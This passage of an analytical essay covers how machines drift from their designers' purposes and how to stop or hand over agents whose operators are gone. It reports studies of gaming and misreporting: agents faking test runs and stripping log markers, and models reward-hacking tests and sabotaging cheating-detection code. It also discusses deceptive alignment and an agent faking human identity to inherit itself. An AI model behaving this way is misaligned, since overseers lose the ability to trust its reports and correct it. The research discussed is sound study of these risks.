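He also imagined a machine that learns from war games when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points with a strategy that destroyed the country.

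Wiener's advice applies equally to slow machines that nobody is watching. If the owner of the bottle factory has died, he cannot stop it, however slowly it runs.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the draughts program, answered him in the same journal four months later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints part of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

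Samuel was right about his own program, which came to play draughts better than he did but never had any goal except winning. His reply mostly fails to answer Wiener, though, because the bottle factory has no will either, and it causes trouble by doing exactly what its programmer specified. Wiener's argument about purposes applies just as well to a perfectly obedient machine, although he did sometimes write as if machines might rebel, for instance when he compared them to clever slaves and remarked that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together.

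In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) thought Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. That may be a fair judgement for 1981, when people seldom trusted computers with important tasks for long.

In a 1952 article called "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?", the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that it can. A machine that only follows its designer's advice about good moves is limited by what the designer knows. But the designer can instead have the machine vary its play at random and keep whatever wins. The designer then doesn't need to know which ways of playing are good.

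If a machine generates 1,024 strategies at random and a tournament picks out the best, the tournament supplies ten bits of information about chess (2¹⁰ = 1,024), none of which came from the designer. But the designer decided that winning was the goal, so a chess machine that wins by methods nobody taught it is still doing what its designer asked. Ashby's argument therefore refutes Samuel's claim about skill but not his claim about purpose.

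### The robot and the sleeper

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to show that a machine could get purposes of its own without anything mysterious happening. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he asks you to suppose you want to see the 25th century and can only get there by hibernating in a cold chamber. You could put the chamber in a well-chosen spot with plenty of supplies, but it couldn't move if the supplies ran out or somebody wanted to build a road there. You could instead build a large robot that carries the chamber around, finds energy and avoids danger.

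The robot can't ask you what to do while you are asleep, and you can't foresee everything it will meet in four centuries. It may meet other robots guarding other sleepers and have to decide whether to compete or cooperate with them. You would therefore have to design it to make its own plans and to change them when things go badly. The puzzle is whether those plans express the robot's purposes or only yours.

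Philosophers usually discuss this in terms of intentionality, their word for aboutness. In the Philosophy Now interview *Minds and Machines*, Dennett gives the example of a map of Dublin, which is about the layout of the streets. The map seems to derive its aboutness from the people who draw and use it, whereas a person's thoughts seem to be about things in their own right. John Searle and Jerry Fodor held that artefacts have only the derived kind. On their view, the robot's purposes would come from the sleeper, however well it looked after itself.

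Dennett replies that if the robot's purposes are borrowed from the sleeper, then ours are borrowed from our genes, and "our own intentionality is exactly like that of the robot". He is drawing on Richard Dawkins, who had described living bodies as survival machines that genes build to carry themselves into the future. But hardly anyone concludes from this that our purposes aren't real, so being a survival machine can't prevent a robot from having real ones.

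In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett adds that the robot has acquired "a certain autonomy" by facing problems during its own lifetime and more or less solving them. He doesn't say this of plants. Thinking of a plant simply as a survival machine explains everything it does. This suggests we can test other machines by asking whether their designer's purpose is enough to explain their behaviour. It is enough for a thermostat, but may not be for the robot after three centuries of making and breaking alliances.

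Many philosophers weren't persuaded by the suggestion that our purposes are derived from natural selection, as a robot's are from its engineer. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being dumbfounded that they could dismiss or ignore it, since the biology behind it wasn't controversial. One reason for resisting it is that genes don't intend anything. Natural selection has no purpose to pass on to us, as an engineer does to a robot, so our purposes can't be derived in the same sense.

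I think the objection is right about the word "derived", but it does little to support Searle and Fodor. If real purposes can develop out of a process that had none, I find it hard to see why they couldn't also develop out of one that an engineer started.

Fred Dretske proposed instead that a creature's inner workings have real meaning only if its own dealings with the world shaped them, not if engineers or natural selection installed them ready-made. On this view, the robot would leave the factory with only the sleeper's purposes but might acquire some of its own by learning. Dennett thinks a particular history can't matter so much, because two machines with the same inner workings would behave in the same way. But he accepts that a machine's recent success in learning to cope with something new is good evidence that it can do so again.

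For simpler machines, Dennett thinks purpose depends on the users. He describes a device in an American drinks machine that accepts US quarters and rejects other coins. Somebody ships it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa looks different but has the same weight, size and metal. The device works exactly as before, but it now counts as a detector of quarter-balboas, so accepting a US quarter is a mistake. Dennett concludes that when two accounts of a thing's purpose are equally well supported, there is no further fact about which is right.

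If the drinks company abandoned the machine, the device would go on accepting and rejecting coins as before, but it might no longer have a purpose, and it would be hard to say what counted as a mistake.

The robot is different because it has a goal. Suppose the sleeper dies in the second century. A robot that learned this and went on protecting the body for another two hundred years would be following its original instructions. If it stopped because there was no longer anybody to protect, that might still be a sensible reading of the same instructions. It would have goal autonomy only if it adopted a quite different final goal.

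People already behave, to some extent, in ways that don't spread their genes. Natural selection favoured ancestors who wanted sex and food, because those wants usually led to surviving children. Contraception now lets people satisfy the first want without having children. This came about because their surroundings changed while their wants stayed the same, without anyone having to rebel against natural selection.

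### Rules that leave something out

The same can happen to human designers, even before the machine starts, because they have to write down what they want and may leave something out.

"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of stories, describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the copying rate began to rise again.

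Ofria discovered that he had been giving every program in the test environment the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. He then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones. Programs then evolved that used their speed-up tricks only some of the time, at random, which let some of them pass the test.

Ofria wanted programs that didn't copy themselves faster, but his system checked only whether they copied themselves faster during the test. Selection favoured whatever passed, although the programs knew nothing about Ofria and had no wish to deceive him. He could repair the test only because he was still watching the copying rate. Harris's result about deception describes the same weakness in a population of AI systems that human judges select.

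Training an AI model can also reward something other than what its designer intended. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for the game's score. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

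### Learning a different goal

Designers sometimes specify exactly what they want and still get something else. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues analysed this problem in "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2019). Training is an optimisation process, and it may produce a system that is itself an optimiser, just as natural selection produced people who make plans. Such a system has its own objective, which they called the mesa-objective to distinguish it from the base objective, the one that training rewards.

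The objective a system learns can differ from the one its designer intended because training can reward or penalise only what the system does. If two objectives lead to the same behaviour on every training example, training cannot distinguish between them. The difference will show only when the system meets a situation in which they lead to different behaviour.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it ran past obstacles and was rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The reward was correct, but in training the agent could earn just as much by going right as by seeking the coin. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

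Hubinger's group were more worried about systems that understand their own training. Suppose a system has a goal that extends beyond the current task, knows that training will change this goal if it misbehaves, and expects training to end one day. It then has a reason to behave as its trainers want until that day. They called this deceptive alignment. It matters for machines that run without people because the system would have been waiting until nobody could correct it.

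In 2019 there was almost nothing but theory about how far a model's behaviour can depart from what its trainers rewarded. There is now some experimental evidence. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. When they then asked it a selected set of unrelated questions, about 20% of its answers were alarming. Some suggested that AI should enslave humans. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

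In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. This copy gave no malicious answers. Apparently only the first model had learned to be malicious, though both had learned to write the same code.

A second experiment was closer to a company's ordinary training. In November 2025 a group at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to make the program exit early so that the tests appeared to pass. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to passing programming tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage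 the code 12% of the time.

MacDiarmid's group largely prevented this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise. The model still cheated but mostly behaved well elsewhere. As in Betley's experiment, the same rewarded behaviour led to quite different results depending on its apparent purpose. Designers don't usually write down that purpose, and they may not know they are teaching it.

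The OpenAI agents that spent their effort in 2026 on tricking a grading system may be a further example, but it's unclear whether they learned to pursue high scores for their own sake or treated a high score as what the task required. The 2025 experiments also don't show a model pursuing one stable goal over months. Hubinger's group had in mind a system that searches for ways to reach an objective. A collection of bad habits could produce the same results without such a search, and the designers would still not get what they wanted.

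A model's weights stay fixed once training has finished, so it doesn't drift any further, but any faults it acquired in training remain until somebody retrains it.

### Bacteria that lose their kill switch

A population that copies itself with variation keeps changing, and it may lose features that its designers added. Biologists have measured this in engineered bacteria. They want to be sure that useful bacteria put into a patient's gut or a polluted field will die afterwards, so they give them a kill switch. This is typically a gene for a poison and a control that keeps the gene off until some chemical disappears or the temperature drops.

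A kill switch gives the bacterium no benefit, and it usually slows growth a little even when it is off, because a small amount of poison leaks out. A mutation that breaks the switch is therefore an advantage, and mutations that disable a gene are much more common than mutations that create a new one.

Lingchong You and colleagues built a circuit that made *E. coli* kill some of its own cells whenever the population became too dense. In ordinary cultures, mutants that escaped the killing soon took over. In 2005, he and Frederick Balagaddé, with others, reported growing the same bacteria in tiny chambers that held at most about 10,000 cells. A population that small produces far fewer mutants, and the circuit kept working for hundreds of hours.

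Even harmless genetic additions can disappear quickly. In 2010 Sean Sleight and colleagues measured how long *E. coli* kept circuits that made the cells glow. One circuit stopped working in fewer than 20 generations, nearly always because the cells had lost the same piece of DNA. The researchers removed the repeated sequence that caused the loss and cut the circuit's output to a quarter. The new version lasted more than 17 times as long. In general, the higher a circuit's output, the sooner the cells lost it.

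A little arithmetic shows why the burden matters so much. Let c be the fraction by which a working switch slows reproduction, and u the chance that a copy breaks it. In a large population that starts with no broken switches, the number of generations until half are broken is roughly:

t = ln(c/u) / −ln(1 − c)

With a burden of 5% and one break per million copies, t is about 210 generations, or a month in Lenski's flasks. Making the switch ten times harder to break increases t to only about 260 generations, while reducing the burden to 1% instead increases it to about 920.

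This assumes that nobody triggers the switch. Once somebody does, the cells with a working switch die and only the mutants survive. US National Institutes of Health guidelines recommend that fewer than one engineered cell in 100 million survive.

Finn Stirling, Pamela Silver and colleagues tried to reduce the burden. In 2017 they described *E. coli* that poison themselves when they get cold, as they would after leaving a warm body. Each cell also makes a small amount of antidote. The researchers built many versions with different balances of poison and antidote, and kept those that didn't harm the cells in normal conditions. Their switches lasted for at least 140 generations. After ten days in the guts of mice, fewer than one cell in 100,000 survived the switch. That is impressive for a kill switch, but could still be a thousand times too many for the guidelines. Another group, at Washington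 University in St. Louis, reported in 2022 that it had built redundancy into its switch, so that a single mutation was less likely to let the bacteria escape.

An alternative is to make the bacteria depend on something that people supply. In 2015 Alexis Rovner, Farren Isaacs and colleagues altered essential proteins in *E. coli* so that they worked only with an amino acid that doesn't occur in nature. They tested about 100 billion of these cells without it and found no survivors. A bacterium can escape a kill switch by breaking it, but to escape this kind of control it would have to repair several proteins. This dependence makes the control last longer, and it also means that the bacteria will die if people stop supplying the amino acid.

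Like the bacteria, self-modifying programs can lose safeguards when variants that disable them do better than those that keep them. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports that some of the system's agents claimed to have run tests when they hadn't. The researchers added a check that looked for markers in the agents' logs, and let the system evolve agents that scored better on it. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them.

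### Goals kept by exact copying

Computers, however, can copy without variation. On this basis, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in "AGI and Lock-In" (2022) that a designer's intent could last almost indefinitely. They argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people can, could faithfully pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless something outside it intervened.

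Human institutions change because their members die and their successors think differently. An AI doesn't have to die, and its owners can store an exact copy and restart it. An institution run by AI could keep a detailed record of its founders' values, or even simulations of the founders' brains to consult about difficult cases. It could also have many AI systems check one another's decisions.

Storing the record accurately is the easy part. Suppose each stored bit has a probability p of one in a thousand of flipping in a year. You keep three copies and, at the end of each year, reset every bit to the majority value. A bit then goes wrong only if at least two of its copies flip, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a million. A record of a billion bits would still have about 3,000 errors a year. With nine copies, you would expect one error in about 8,000 years, and with 15,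 one in about 150 billion years. Real storage systems use codes that need much less space.

That calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, which is why Finnveden's group would keep them in different places. It also assumes that something replaces the disks and compares the copies each year. To last a million years, an institution would need to run the mines and chip plants itself or have people willing to run them.

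Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also have to assume that AGI is possible and that its builders can make it reliably pursue the values they choose. The experiments of 2025 suggest that builders can't yet do this. And the institution would have to be strong enough to defeat any rival. They suppose, for example, that most of the world's economic and military powers might agree to set it up.

Even if the arithmetic is right, error correction may not protect an AI's goals. In the discussion of *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, one participant suggests that an aligned AI could design a successor with enough error correction to stay uncorrupted until the end of the universe. The reply is that this attributes "a magical quality" to error-correcting codes. A code can repair a bit because the bit had a definite original value. When an AI faces a situation that nobody foresaw, there is no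 stored answer for the code to compare its decision with.

This seems right about codes, but Finnveden's group don't rely on codes alone. Restarting an AI from its original copy would undo any drift in its goals, just as thawing a sample from Lenski's freezer brings back bacteria of an earlier generation. But the restored AI would have to learn about the intervening centuries before it could do anything useful, and learning might change its goals again. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, its owners could protect that file and let the rest of the system learn. In present models, however, any goals seem to be spread through the same weights as the knowledge.

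Having AI systems check one another also has a weakness. Majority voting works on disks because they fail independently, but a thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake at the same time, so a majority vote would not catch it. Checkers built and trained separately would help more, though they might also differ in how they interpret the founders' intent.

Exact copying protects the founders' intent from random change, but it also preserves any mistakes they made when they wrote it down or trained the system to follow it. Leibniz could recommend a world that never needed mending because he thought its maker had foreseen everything. Human founders would need to let later people correct their mistakes, but any way of doing so could also let somebody change the values the founders wanted to keep.

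## Ending or handing over a process whose operator is gone

To correct a running process, somebody needs both the right and the means to change it. When an operator dies, resigns or goes bankrupt, there may be nobody left who has both. Armies faced this problem with the mines they left behind long before AI agents existed, and lawyers have dealt with something similar for centuries in wills and bankruptcies. There are four main remedies, each with different requirements.

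| Remedy | What the operator must do before leaving | What has to happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in expiry | Fit a mechanism that works | Nothing, unless the mechanism fails |
| Named successor | Record who takes over | Somebody notices that the operator has gone, and the successor accepts |
| Cutting off supplies | Nothing | Somebody finds the suppliers and gets them to stop |
| Legal responsibility | Nothing, if the law already covers the case | A court finds a person or company it can hold to account |

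### Expiry built in

By 1907, mines left over from the Russo-Japanese War had killed hundreds of civilians off the coast of China. The convention that governments adopted in response at The Hague that year forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed.

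Under these rules, expiry depends on loss of control rather than a date. An anchored mine can remain live as long as it stays in place and somebody watches it. If nobody is watching it any longer, the navy must warn shipowners where the danger is, but may wait until military needs allow.

The convention had two large gaps. Countries that didn't yet own suitable mines merely promised to convert their old ones as soon as possible. The rules also applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined the convention. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article from the U.S. Naval War College, the rules have never strictly applied in any war since, though they have influenced the customary law on sea mines.

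*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, requires that when aircraft or artillery scatter anti-personnel mines, at most 10% fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up can fail in at most 1% of the mines that didn't destroy themselves (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001).

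The back-up for a mine's self-destruct mechanism is typically a battery that runs down, which disables the mine. A broken part can prevent self-destruction, but a battery goes flat without any part having to work. This makes it a good design for something nobody will come back to check, although a disabled mine still contains explosive.

According to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the U.S. Congress's auditors, the Pentagon claimed that its mines self-destruct with 99.99% reliability. This is far better than the protocol requires. At that rate, about 12 of the roughly 118,000 self-destructing mines U.S. forces used in the 1991 Gulf War should have failed. But POGO's *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq* reports that a clearance contractor found 1,977 duds in one of seven sectors of Kuwait. Even if all 118,000 mines had landed in that sector, the failure rate would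 be 1.7%, nearly 170 times the claimed rate. The Pentagon disputed the contractor's report but gave GAO no figures of its own. Some of the duds may have had flat batteries by then, so the count doesn't show how many could still explode.

Self-destructing bomblets from cluster munitions have also done worse in war than in tests. The M85, widely considered the best available, had a failure rate of about 2% in Norwegian tests, but Norwegian People's Aid concluded in *M85* (2007) that the rate in combat was probably around 10%. When it re-released the study in 2025, the organisation added that even a 1% rate would have left roughly 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war. Likewise, an expiry mechanism for AI agents that worked 99% of the time would leave 10,000 out of every million running.

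A separate 1997 treaty bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that expire. Several European countries have recently left it. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use and production of mines.

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, proposes that an AI agent should stop after a certain number of steps until a person restarts it. In the podcast *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), he bases the idea on the internet, where computers called routers pass along data in small packets. A badly configured network could send a packet round in circles forever, so each packet carries a number called its "time to live". Every router reduces the number by one, and the router that brings it to zero discards the packet. Zittrain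 thinks other people should be able to see an agent's limit, since an agent allowed a million steps might deserve some suspicion.

A limit on steps would be a poor way to stop a slow agent. An agent that runs every four hours and takes ten steps each time would need more than 45 years to take a million. A time limit would work better for an agent whose owner may have died. For example, GitHub, which hosts software projects, turns off scheduled programs in public projects after 60 days without activity.

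A packet's time to live works because routers enforce it. A host or model provider would similarly have to enforce an agent's limit. If the limit existed only in the agent's own code, a population of self-modifying agents could lose it, as engineered bacteria lose their kill switches.

Renewal also has to involve a person. The certificates that websites use to prove their identity expire, after 90 days in the case of the free provider Let's Encrypt, but a program usually renews them automatically, so renewals could continue for years after a website's owner has died. However, a person who is asked each time may agree without scrutiny. Zittrain gives the example of an app that shows a dancing hamster, where people who want to see the hamster will grant whatever permissions the app requests.

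### A named successor

Amended Protocol II allows anti-personnel mines that don't expire if they are inside a fenced area that soldiers monitor. The army must clear them before it abandons the area, unless another country's forces accept responsibility for the fences and the eventual clearance. An enemy that drives the army out must maintain the protections as far as it can. According to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, the government that controls the territory after the war is responsible for clearing the mines. The side that laid them must help with information and equipment.

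The protocol can name a default successor because somebody usually controls the ground where mines lie. An agent inside a company also has a default successor, since it normally belongs to the company and not to the employee who set it up. If that employee leaves, the company still owns the agent, but perhaps nobody else knows that it exists. An agent that uses the employee's login will usually stop when the company closes that account, but one with a separate account will keep working with whatever access the employee gave it.

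No official body seems to count orphaned AI agents, but there is evidence about a related problem, accounts that stay open after they are no longer needed. The U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency tests the defences of government bodies and companies. In fiscal year 2022, 54% of its successful test attacks used valid accounts. That category includes former employees' accounts that nobody had removed, but also default administrator passwords. In February 2024 the agency described an intruder who had entered a state government's network through a former employee's administrator account. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranked the failure to remove unneeded accounts first in its 2025 list of risks from accounts that belong to programs.

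Microsoft's tools for managing agents let a company record a human sponsor for each one and pass the role to the sponsor's manager if the sponsor leaves. This remedy is sensible and fairly easy for a company, which already has a list of who works for whom and finds out quickly when someone leaves. If the company itself fails, a liquidator takes over its property and can sell the agents or switch them off. In England, anything a dissolved company still owned passes to the Crown, which can refuse it.

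A blockchain has no staff to reassign an agent when its owner dies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, by Botao Amber Hu and Fangting, describes a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 20 February 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir. Once witnesses have confirmed the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent goes to a commons governed by the community. ERC-7878, a real draft standard, lets people leave digital tokens in a will, but tokens, unlike agents, can't keep trading on their own while the estate is being settled.

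Hu and Fangting then tested their own proposal by attacking and defending it with help from language models. A blockchain can't observe a death, so it has to rely on witnesses, whom a thief could bribe to declare a living owner dead. Someone with a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep the agent's earnings. Worst of all, an automatic transfer on death gives the heir a reason to kill the owner. Hu and Fangting responded by requiring more witnesses and a waiting period in which the owner could object, but each repair brought back the kind of institution that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

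The standard also needs a way to prove that an heir is human. In the final stage of the exercise, an agent acquires a false human identity and uses it to inherit itself. The register then lists a verified human owner who doesn't exist. Hu and Fangting could add a stricter identity check, but they conclude that the standard fails once an agent can pass one. Compliance is also voluntary, because nothing on a blockchain stops people from launching agents that ignore the standard.

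That the standard is voluntary seems less damaging than its other problems. Most people who launch an agent do not want it to become ownerless, so many would name an heir if the form asked for one. This would prevent many agents from being left ownerless by accident, but it would not stop an owner who wanted the agent to answer to nobody. Hu and Fangting also leave open what should happen if an heir refuses to take over the agent, which could be common if it has debts or a bad reputation.

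### Cutting off supplies

An agent stops when it can no longer cover its running costs or when its suppliers refuse its payments. Many abandoned agents probably stop by accident, when a credit card expires.

Zittrain considers an ordinary subscription a natural checkpoint, because somebody has to keep paying and the payments can be traced. Paying in advance removes that checkpoint. He says somebody could buy ten years of computing at once, or put $500 into an agent that makes a particular person's life miserable online. The agent might still be running long after the buyer had forgotten the grudge.

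A flat battery permanently disables a mine. When an agent on a blockchain runs out of money, however, Hu and Fangting note that anyone can revive it by topping up its wallet, even decades later.

To cut off an agent, somebody has to find its suppliers, and the suppliers have to be able to tell it apart from their other customers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes agent identifiers, monitoring and activity logs, and examines what hardware and software providers could do when no single company is in charge. A hosting company can easily close one account, but cutting the power to a whole data centre would stop everyone else's work too. Intervening in a single Ethereum contract, The DAO, required new software for the entire network. Some suppliers don't know they are supplying anything, such as the owners of computers infected with PlugX.

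The U.S. Treasury tried this remedy on a program in August 2022, when it imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that pools deposits so that users can later withdraw the same amount without revealing where it came from. The Treasury said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. After the sanctions, the Tornado Cash website went offline, GitHub removed the code, and a company that issues digital dollars froze those held at the service's addresses.

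The contracts themselves kept working, because anyone could still call them through Ethereum. "Regulating Decentralized Systems" (Brownworth, Durfee, Lee and Martin, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024) reports that the number of transactions and the variety of users fell lastingly after the sanctions, but the flow of money into the largest pool recovered completely. The sanctions therefore seem to have deterred casual users more than those who moved large sums.

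### Legal responsibility

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury, and on 26 November 2024 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The 1977 sanctions law it had relied on lets the government block property in which a foreign person or group has an interest. The court reasoned that property has to be something people can own, and that owners can normally exclude others. In 2020, more than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's ability to change or delete the main contracts. After that, nobody could exclude any user, including the North Koreans, so the contracts weren't property and the Treasury couldn't block them.

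The court accepted that the program could do real harm, but said that updating the law was a job for Congress. In March 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions, and the following month a federal judge in Texas barred it from reimposing them.

The ruling concerns only the meaning of "property" in one sanctions law, so it doesn't put ownerless software beyond the law in general. It also covers only contracts that nobody can change. An agent that somebody can still update or switch off would be easier to treat as property, and any money it holds is a separate matter from its code.

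Prosecutors had more success against the developers. A Dutch court convicted one of them, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. These cases were possible because the developers were alive and the authorities knew who they were, but the convictions didn't stop the program.

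Laws on human oversight have a similar limitation. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that the people responsible can oversee them in use and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. An organisation that uses one must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment agreed that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

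A company that left such a system running with nobody assigned to it would be breaking these rules, but they can't be enforced against a company that no longer exists. If a provider goes bankrupt, the Act requires member states to arrange for the authorities to have access to the provider's documentation, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for stopping the system. The oversight duties also don't cover an ordinary agent that orders stock for a shop.

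When a process has no operator, compensation is easier to arrange than control. New EU product liability rules, which cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, allow member states to compensate victims from a public or industry scheme if the company responsible is insolvent or no longer exists.

Zittrain wants to make responsible people easier to find by giving agents the equivalent of a licence plate. Other people would see the plate, and the authorities could trace the owner. As an incentive, he suggests capping liability for people who label their agents. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* similarly proposes that technical standards for agents share a principle of verifiable human delegation. If the owner has died, a plate can at least lead to the executors of the estate. But somebody has to keep the register up to date, and owners who have forgotten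 their agents are unlikely to report a change of address.

### Processes worth keeping

Some processes should continue after their operator has gone. When the British energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, about 1.6 million households still needed gas and electricity. The government used a special procedure for energy companies, under which administrators kept the service running with public money until Octopus Energy took over the customers a year later. Ordinary insolvency law puts creditors first, which would be a poor rule for an energy supplier. Few computer programs have such an arrangement, even when many people depend on them.

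The users who sued over Tornado Cash wanted an ownerless program to stay available. One of them had used it to donate to Ukraine anonymously. Because the program was permanent, its developers could not later take it away from him or from the North Korean hackers who also used it.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, by Hu and Iris Long, explores keeping an agent running for a more personal reason, to carry out a dead person's wishes. Companies already offer digital "ghosts" that imitate the dead, but these disappear when nobody pays the server bill. An ordinary will depends on an executor, who may ignore it. Under Hu and Long's design, a person's will would start an agent after their death and give it money and memories. The agent would cover its running costs from the returns on the money and cut back its activities if those returns fell. People can draft such wills on a website and rehearse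 them with a simulated agent, but none has taken effect.

Participants have mostly expressed modest wishes so far. One wanted the agent to keep retouching their social media photos forever, so as not to "look worse dead than I did alive". Another, from a Chinese tradition in which families honour their ancestors by burning paper money, liked the idea that grandchildren could send an ancestor money it could actually spend, on its own computing. A Christian participant asked whether an agent that kept repaying people could still atone for things the participant had done.

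Respecting such wishes places little burden on other people if the agent only looks after photographs, but the burden could be heavy if the agent owned land or ran a business. English judges developed the rule against perpetuities to stop the dead from controlling property indefinitely. Roughly speaking, a condition in a will had to take effect within 21 years of the death of somebody who was alive when the will began to operate. Hu and Long acknowledge that an agent nobody can overrule would bring back the problem this rule was meant to contain. They would let the person making the will agree in advance to a way of ending the agent, such as a decision by descendants or a court. But that person might choose badly, or leave the decision to a group that dies out.

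Human executors can also improve on their instructions. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and people can read *The Trial* because Brod refused. Hu and Long observe that a faithful agent would have burned the manuscripts. Kafka's wishes conflicted with his readers' interests, and someone who thinks Brod was wrong might count the agent's obedience in its favour.

Benjamin Franklin's will combined fixed instructions with human management. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for loans at 5% to young married tradesmen who had served an apprenticeship. He named local managers and set the scheme to end after 200 years. Apprenticeships became rare long before then, so later managers found other uses for the money. An agent that followed Franklin's original instructions exactly would have found few eligible borrowers for much of the second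 century. By 1990 Boston's fund was worth about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million.
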